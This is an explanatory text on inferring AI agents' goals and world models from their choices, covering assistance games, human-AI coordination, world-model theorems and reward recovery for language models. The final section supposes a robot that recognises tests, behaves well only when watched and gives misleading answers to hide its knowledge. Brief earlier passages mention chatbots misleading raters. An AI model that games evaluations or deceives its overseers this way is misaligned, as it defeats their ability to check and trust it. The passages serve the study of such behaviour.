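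Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns a policy directly from rewards. It failed, apparently because the rewards were too noisy. The assistant's early guesses were usually wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, along with other changes, helped a little. But they warn that an assistant with this reward might stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

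AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One neural network makes four predictions from the history of the game: which action the assistant should take, how much reward will follow, what the person will do next, and which type of block belongs in each place. The search uses these predictions to try out possible futures. Because the network gives separate probabilities for each place in the grid, it does not have to list the $10^{400}$ possible houses.

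The assistant also needed simulated people to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and compared eight models of them. Models that planned to maximise reward built much faster than people do and predicted their actions badly. Models that copied people's actions predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. The most useful models combined copying with some planning. They predicted almost as well and built at about the same speed as people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose one of these to train and test their assistants:

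| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| Predicts what the person will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with different assistants, in random order after a practice round. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained to copy an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. For example, when a person broke one block of a wall that was too high, it broke the others.

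Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. The usual method rewards replies that human raters like, which can encourage a chatbot to mislead them. In an assistance game, the reward would depend on whether the chatbot completed the user's hidden task, which would encourage it to ask questions and reduce the incentive to deceive.

### Partners who don't do the best thing

A program that plays chess can safely assume its opponent will find the best move, because a mistake by the opponent only helps it. In a shared task, one partner's mistake hurts both partners. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tests the consequences of this difference in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in pots and serve the soup.

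Some of the agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with other agents trained in the same way, and others by playing with a simple model trained to copy people's moves. The first kind scored very well with the partners they had trained with and much worse with a simulated human. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and stood waiting for a partner who had gone to fill the bottom one. In another they expected everyone to walk round the counter in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

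Sixty people then played with one type of agent each. The agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues think this is because real people adapted to the awkward agents. The human model was also poor in two of the kitchens.

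A planner is more sensitive to such errors. Carroll and colleagues gave one planner the exact model that controlled its simulated partner, and the two coordinated well. When they gave the planner a similar model trained on different players, it got stuck in loops. An agent trained by reinforcement learning with the same imperfect model still did better than agents that had trained only with each other.

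Practising with a clumsy partner may simply make an agent more adaptable, whether or not the partner resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) gives the idea some support. It describes an agent trained to cope with several ways of sharing the work. In one kitchen, that agent scored better with 25 people than an expert human partner did.

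An agent's practice partners need to differ in what they want as well as in how they play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent that had practised with many partners, all pursuing the highest score, and was then paired with a player who preferred to make tomato soup. The agent ignored the player's trips to fetch tomatoes, added onions to the pot and ruined the order.

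A wrong model can also stop a helper from asking, as the robot making drinks shows. Suppose the robot assumes the woman reaches for the right cup 99% of the time. It then values watching at 8.9 and asking at 7.5, so it watches. If she really takes whichever cup is clean and picks the matching one only 60% of the time, watching is worth just 5, and the robot loses 2.5 by not asking. If it instead assumes she is right 60% of the time when she is right 99% of the time, it asks an unnecessary question and loses only 1.4.

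People may also be unsure what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a person who is learning which of several options is most rewarding, while a robot sees the choices but not the rewards. A robot that assumes the person already knows will mistake experiments for preferences. One person may also do better than another alone but worse with a robot's help. For example, a person who returns to a café after every good lunch and switches after every bad one may be overreacting to single meals, but the robot can infer from each choice whether the last lunch was good.

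## Working out an AI agent's world model and goals from its choices

A robot in a test corridor is easier to study than Harold Zurcher was. An observer can give it tasks that nobody needs done, return it to its starting point, and give the same task to a hundred copies of it. The observer may also know what reward the robot's makers trained it on, while no equivalent record exists for a person.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) relates three quantities, which are the environment, the agent's goal and its policy. Planning derives the policy from the environment and the goal, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the goal from the environment and the policy. The paper instead infers the environment's transition probabilities from the goal and the policy. An approximation of these probabilities is called a *world model*. Experimenters who study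 animals have to infer mistaken beliefs and preferences together, but an observer who can give a machine its goal only has to infer its beliefs.

### A robot and a sticky door

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the state, has at least two actions and doesn't randomise. It accepts goals as instructions, such as reaching a state eventually, reaching one on the next step, or doing several such things in order. The main assumption is that the agent is competent enough to succeed, on every goal up to some length, at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

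Suppose a robot has learned to use a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes, and an observer wants to recover that number from the robot's choices. The observer gives it a goal that it can reach in either of two ways:

- step left, then push the door ten times and have it open at most $k$ times;
- step right, then push the door ten times and have it open more than $k$ times.

The door shuts again after each push. The robot can't influence how often it opens, so the only choice that matters is the first step:

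| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ openings | Chance of more than $k$ | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

A robot that always picks the likelier option switches from right to left at $k = 7$. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the door opens with probability between 0.645 and 0.741. The observer doesn't have to wait for the pushes, because the robot's first step reveals its choice. If the observer starts with a middle value of $k$ and halves the remaining range each time, four questions are enough to find the switch, or seven for goals of a hundred pushes.

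A less competent robot may switch too early or too late. If $\delta = 0.5$, it may choose the less likely option as long as that option is at least half as likely as the other, so it might switch at 6, 7 or 8. This table gives the probabilities that are consistent with a switch at 7 out of 10 or at 70 out of 100:

| Robot's failure rate | Ten pushes | A hundred pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.645 to 0.741 | 0.694 to 0.704 |
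| 0.5 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.72 |

For any transition probability $p$ and any number of pushes $n$, Richens and colleagues prove that a switch at $k^*$ satisfies

$$\left|\frac{k^*}{n} - p\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n(1-\delta)}}$$

Quadrupling the number of pushes halves the bound. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate world model, if its failure rate stays below 1 on long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If each push has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking the door, a robot can do well on ten-push goals while treating a break as impossible.

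### What a competent policy must contain

The bets on the noodle shop measured the woman's own probabilities, whether or not they were accurate. In the robot's case, the competence assumption ensures that the probability inferred from its choices is also close to the door's true probability of opening. A robot that wrongly thinks the door opens half the time would switch at $k = 5$, and so aim for an outcome with probability 0.15 when one with probability 0.85 is available. It would succeed less than a fifth as often as it could, which is too rarely to meet the competence assumption with $\delta = 0.5$. Richens and colleagues point out that if one instead assumes the agent is competent relative to its own beliefs, the same questions recover its subjective model.

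They also prove that the method reveals nothing about an agent that handles only immediate goals. Suppose a robot only ever has to open a door on its next step, and it chooses to push rather than pull. Pushing might work 90% of the time and pulling 20%, or both might work 1% of the time. The robot can know that pushing is at least as good as pulling without knowing either probability, and that is all it needs to make the choice.

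The theorem shows that if an agent does handle long goals, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct the environment. It doesn't show that the agent consults a model when it plans, or that any part of the agent resembles one. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) studies how much information about the world one can extract from an optimal policy for a single goal. It also makes no claim about the form a model takes inside the agent.

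Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. The average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.171 with the least experience and the shortest goals to 0.031 with the most experience and the longest goals. For the least experienced agents, longer goals reduced the error only to 0.155, because the method can't recover knowledge that an agent doesn't have. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's competence condition, but the method still worked well on average.

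However, these agents planned with an explicit model that they had learned from the random steps. The experiment therefore shows that the questions can recover a model that is already there, but it doesn't test the more surprising claim that agents built without an explicit model must contain one too.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. At one half, the robot could choose its first step by tossing a coin every time and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The observer can ask the robot to choose between the door opening several times in a row and staying shut several times in a row. With $p = 0.7$, three openings in a row have probability 0.343, four have probability 0.240,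 and a single failure has probability 0.3. An optimal robot therefore prefers three openings to one failure, but one failure to four openings. These two choices show that $p$ is between 0.682 and 0.724, a narrower range than the observer got from the four questions about ten pushes.

The extension to POMDPs is stranger because it holds even if the agent can't tell any states apart. A robot that can't see the door can reach these goals by moving at random until it has made enough pushes, and it needs to know the odds only to choose its first step. It may never find out that it has reached the goal. This works because the goals refer to the real state of the door. If they referred to the robot's observations instead, Cifuentes notes, a robot that saw nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the world.

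### Reading the model from an agent's stored values

Many reinforcement learning agents store an estimate of $EU_s[a]$, the long-run value of each action, without representing the transition probabilities. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) recover those probabilities from the values. Their method, *P-learning*, uses the Bellman equation, as ordinary planning does, but treats the values as known and the transition probabilities as unknown.

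Suppose pushing a door leaves it open, ajar or shut, and that for one goal these results are worth 10, 4 and 0. If the agent values a push at 6.4, it may give the results probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, or of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. A second goal, for which "ajar" is worth 10 and the other results are worth 0, distinguishes these two cases. The agent values a push at 1 if it has the first set of probabilities and at 6 if it has the second. With three known possible results, the agent's values for two suitable goals are always enough to determine all three probabilities, because the probabilities must add up to 1.

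An observer may need several goals to identify one environment, much as the observer of the bus managers usually needed two environments to identify one reward. Letcher and colleagues prove that a single goal is almost always enough in a finite world without randomness, but that the guarantee requires as many goals as there are states in a fully random one.

A later experiment filled a gap in the earlier one by testing P-learning on agents that had never learned an explicit model. One agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm and had trained on only four target positions for the arm's fingertip. Its stored values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. Policies trained entirely inside that model were nearly optimal in the real simulator, even for reaching a target speed, which the agent had never practised. Across networks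 of different sizes, agents with higher returns also contained more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error.

In another task, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to drive a car to certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true model. The agents seem to have learned similar models of the car despite their different goals, although some of the shared error could come from the extraction method. P-learning also applies to fewer cases than the either-or questions do, because it needs access to the agent's values and rewards and doesn't yet cover POMDPs.

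### Measuring how strongly an agent pursues a goal

So far the observer has chosen the goal and assumed that the agent pursues it. Before running IRL on an agent whose goal is unknown, it is worth checking whether any goal explains its behaviour well.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compare two predictions of an agent's actions. One is a softmax policy for a proposed reward, and the other is a random choice among the available actions. Their measure is

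$$\max_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Big(\log C_\alpha(a_t; s_t) - \log \tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big)\Big]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\alpha$ is whatever noise level predicts the agent best. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best softmax prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69. So would a mouse that always went away from it, because $\alpha$ can be negative and a consistent aversion is just as predictable.

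The measure was tested on a small grid with a cliff, a goal square and a wind that sometimes pushed the agent off course. The score fell as the agent's actions became more random. It also fell when the goal was enlarged and the agent stayed optimal, because more policies then do well and success is weaker evidence that the agent is aiming for the goal. When the score was instead calculated using the best-fitting reward, it stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest part of the enlarged goal.

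If the reward can depend on the agent's own actions, any agent that doesn't randomise gets the top score, for much the same reason that Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could explain any policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn against measuring a language model's goal-directedness using rewards that depend on the text it writes. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure that is easier to compute, based on whether a policy is nearly optimal for many rewards that are zero in most states.

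Both of these measures can give a low score to an agent that tries hard but lacks ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate effort from ability by defining goal-directedness as

$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of abilities} - \text{random performance}}$$

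One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers tested how well the model could measure by giving it a separate task where it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well every time. For example, if random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 16.2 cm and the model's real towers average 15.9 cm, the model scores 0.75, because it gained 0.9 cm of a possible 1.2 cm over random.

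Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models fell short of a full score on some tasks, often because they took too few measurements, and encouraging prompts helped only somewhat. Each model's score was fairly consistent across tasks. All eight models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems, but the design is still useful. An observer who used IRL on the tower task alone might infer that a model's reward function penalises measuring. But the same model measures more in the separate task, which involves only height, so a fixed penalty does not fully explain its behaviour.

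### Recovering a language model's training reward

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a language model to write replies that score well under a reward model, which is used in place of human judges. One can describe this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a piece of text. An observer who knows the true reward can check whether IRL recovers it.

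In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They first trained both models to avoid toxic language, using a reward model they had chosen. They then used IRL to search for a reward that scored the desired outputs above the toxic ones by a clear margin. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one.

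They also trained new models on the recovered rewards. This table gives the proportion of toxic outputs on one of their tests:

| Model size | Before RLHF | RLHF with the original reward | RLHF with the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 5.6% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 410 million | 6.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The recovered rewards worked about as well as the originals. But Joselowitz and colleagues had already sorted the training sentences into toxic and non-toxic, which strongly indicated the goal, so the experiment doesn't show that IRL would discover a goal nobody suspected. The recovered reward was also far from unique. Training produced sixty reward functions, one from each of sixty rounds, and eight of those they compared classified sentences about equally well while giving them quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones.

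*IR³* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need sorted sentences. It compares a model's replies before and after RLHF, and assumes that training multiplied each reply's probability by the exponential of its reward, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. If training made one reply four times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by $\log 8$, or about 2.1. The paper acknowledges that several rewards can still produce the same policy. The comparison also reveals only what training changed, so the recovered reward would not include a preference that the model already had and kept.

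Even if the recovered reward perfectly matched the training reward, there would be some doubt about the model's own goal. A model that has learned to avoid a list of rude words may behave just like one that avoids insults, except when an insult contains none of those words. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using cognitive models of how people infer each other's goals as another benchmark for recovered rewards.

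### Does a language model have stable rewards?

The MDP description has some practical advantages when the agent is a language model. The observer knows what text the model received, whereas Baker and colleagues had to work out what a student could see at each step of his walk. The observer can also measure the model's choice probabilities directly by running it many times from the same text, instead of waiting years for enough decisions to accumulate, as with the bus engines.

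Whether one reward function explains those choices is a separate question. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a maze where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach a goal. The model saw the whole map at every step but not its own earlier moves, so the task was an MDP with 142 possible states. The study recorded 3,194 decisions, used IRL to infer how much the model valued each state, and trained *probes*, which are small classifiers, to read the model's beliefs about the state from its internal activity.

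When the model had to choose before writing any reasoning, the inferred values predicted 29.2% of its actions on held-out test data, compared with 25% for guessing among the four directions. When it chose after reasoning, they predicted 45.2%. The same method recovered much more of the structure in an optimal planner's actions, so the method alone doesn't explain the poor result.

Okcu and colleagues also measured how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given its own beliefs. Suppose a probe gives a probability of 0.9 that the model thinks it is in a place where going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 0, and 0.1 that it thinks the reverse. Going right is then worth 1.8 on average and going left 0.2. If the model goes left, its *belief-action gap* is 1.6. The average gap in the maze fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the model's beliefs,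 as measured by the probes, were less precise after reasoning. The researchers describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

These failures suggest that wrong beliefs do not always explain bad moves. The averages are harder to interpret because they rely on the inferred values, which still predicted fewer than half of the model's actions. When an action looks inconsistent with the model's goal, IRL may have inferred the wrong goal.

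The model's preferred action also changed six times on average while it reasoned, before settling about halfway through. When the researchers inserted reasoning from a different decision, the model's action followed the inserted text. The state used to predict the model's action must therefore include what it has written so far as well as the map of the maze.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether a language model agent had a stable goal. The agent coped well when the researchers changed a task without making it harder, as one would expect if it had a stable goal. But irrelevant features that resembled a goal affected its behaviour. It also did worse on harder tasks, though this is weaker evidence against a stable goal because it may reflect limited ability.

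One can always make an MDP fit an agent's choices perfectly by adding details such as the prompt's wording to the state and letting the reward depend on them. If a model chooses differently when one word of the prompt changes, it then has a different reward for each wording, and a reward inferred from one prompt doesn't help predict behaviour under the next. To be useful, a single reward has to predict choices under wordings that were not used to fit it. The evidence so far supports treating a language model as having such a reward within a familiar kind of task, after it has reasoned, and with a good deal of noise, but it doesn't support inferring a single reward that holds everywhere.

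### When the agent recognises a test

People often behave differently when somebody is watching, and a machine that can tell a test from ordinary use may do so too. Copying the machine gives less protection against this than one might expect. Suppose an observer assigns a probability of 0.1 to a delivery robot being dangerous, meaning that it would take a forbidden shortcut whenever it doesn't think it is being tested. A dangerous robot would recognise any given test with probability 0.8 and behave well in it. If the robot passes one test, the probability that it is dangerous falls only to 0.082.

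Now the observer gives the same test to ten copies of the robot, and all ten pass. If something in the test reveals that it is a test, all the copies will notice, so ten passes are no more informative than one and the probability stays at 0.082. Passing ten different tests would lower the probability to 0.012, as long as whether the robot recognises one test doesn't depend on whether it recognises the others.

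The most informative questions may also be the easiest for an agent to recognise as tests. Hardly any owner would ask a robot to have a door open at most seven times in ten. A robot that wanted to hide what it knew could switch at $k = 5$ whenever it got such a request, and its answers would fit an honest belief that the door opens half the time. The observer might discover otherwise only from the robot's ordinary deliveries, where it chose routes that made sense only if the door usually opened.
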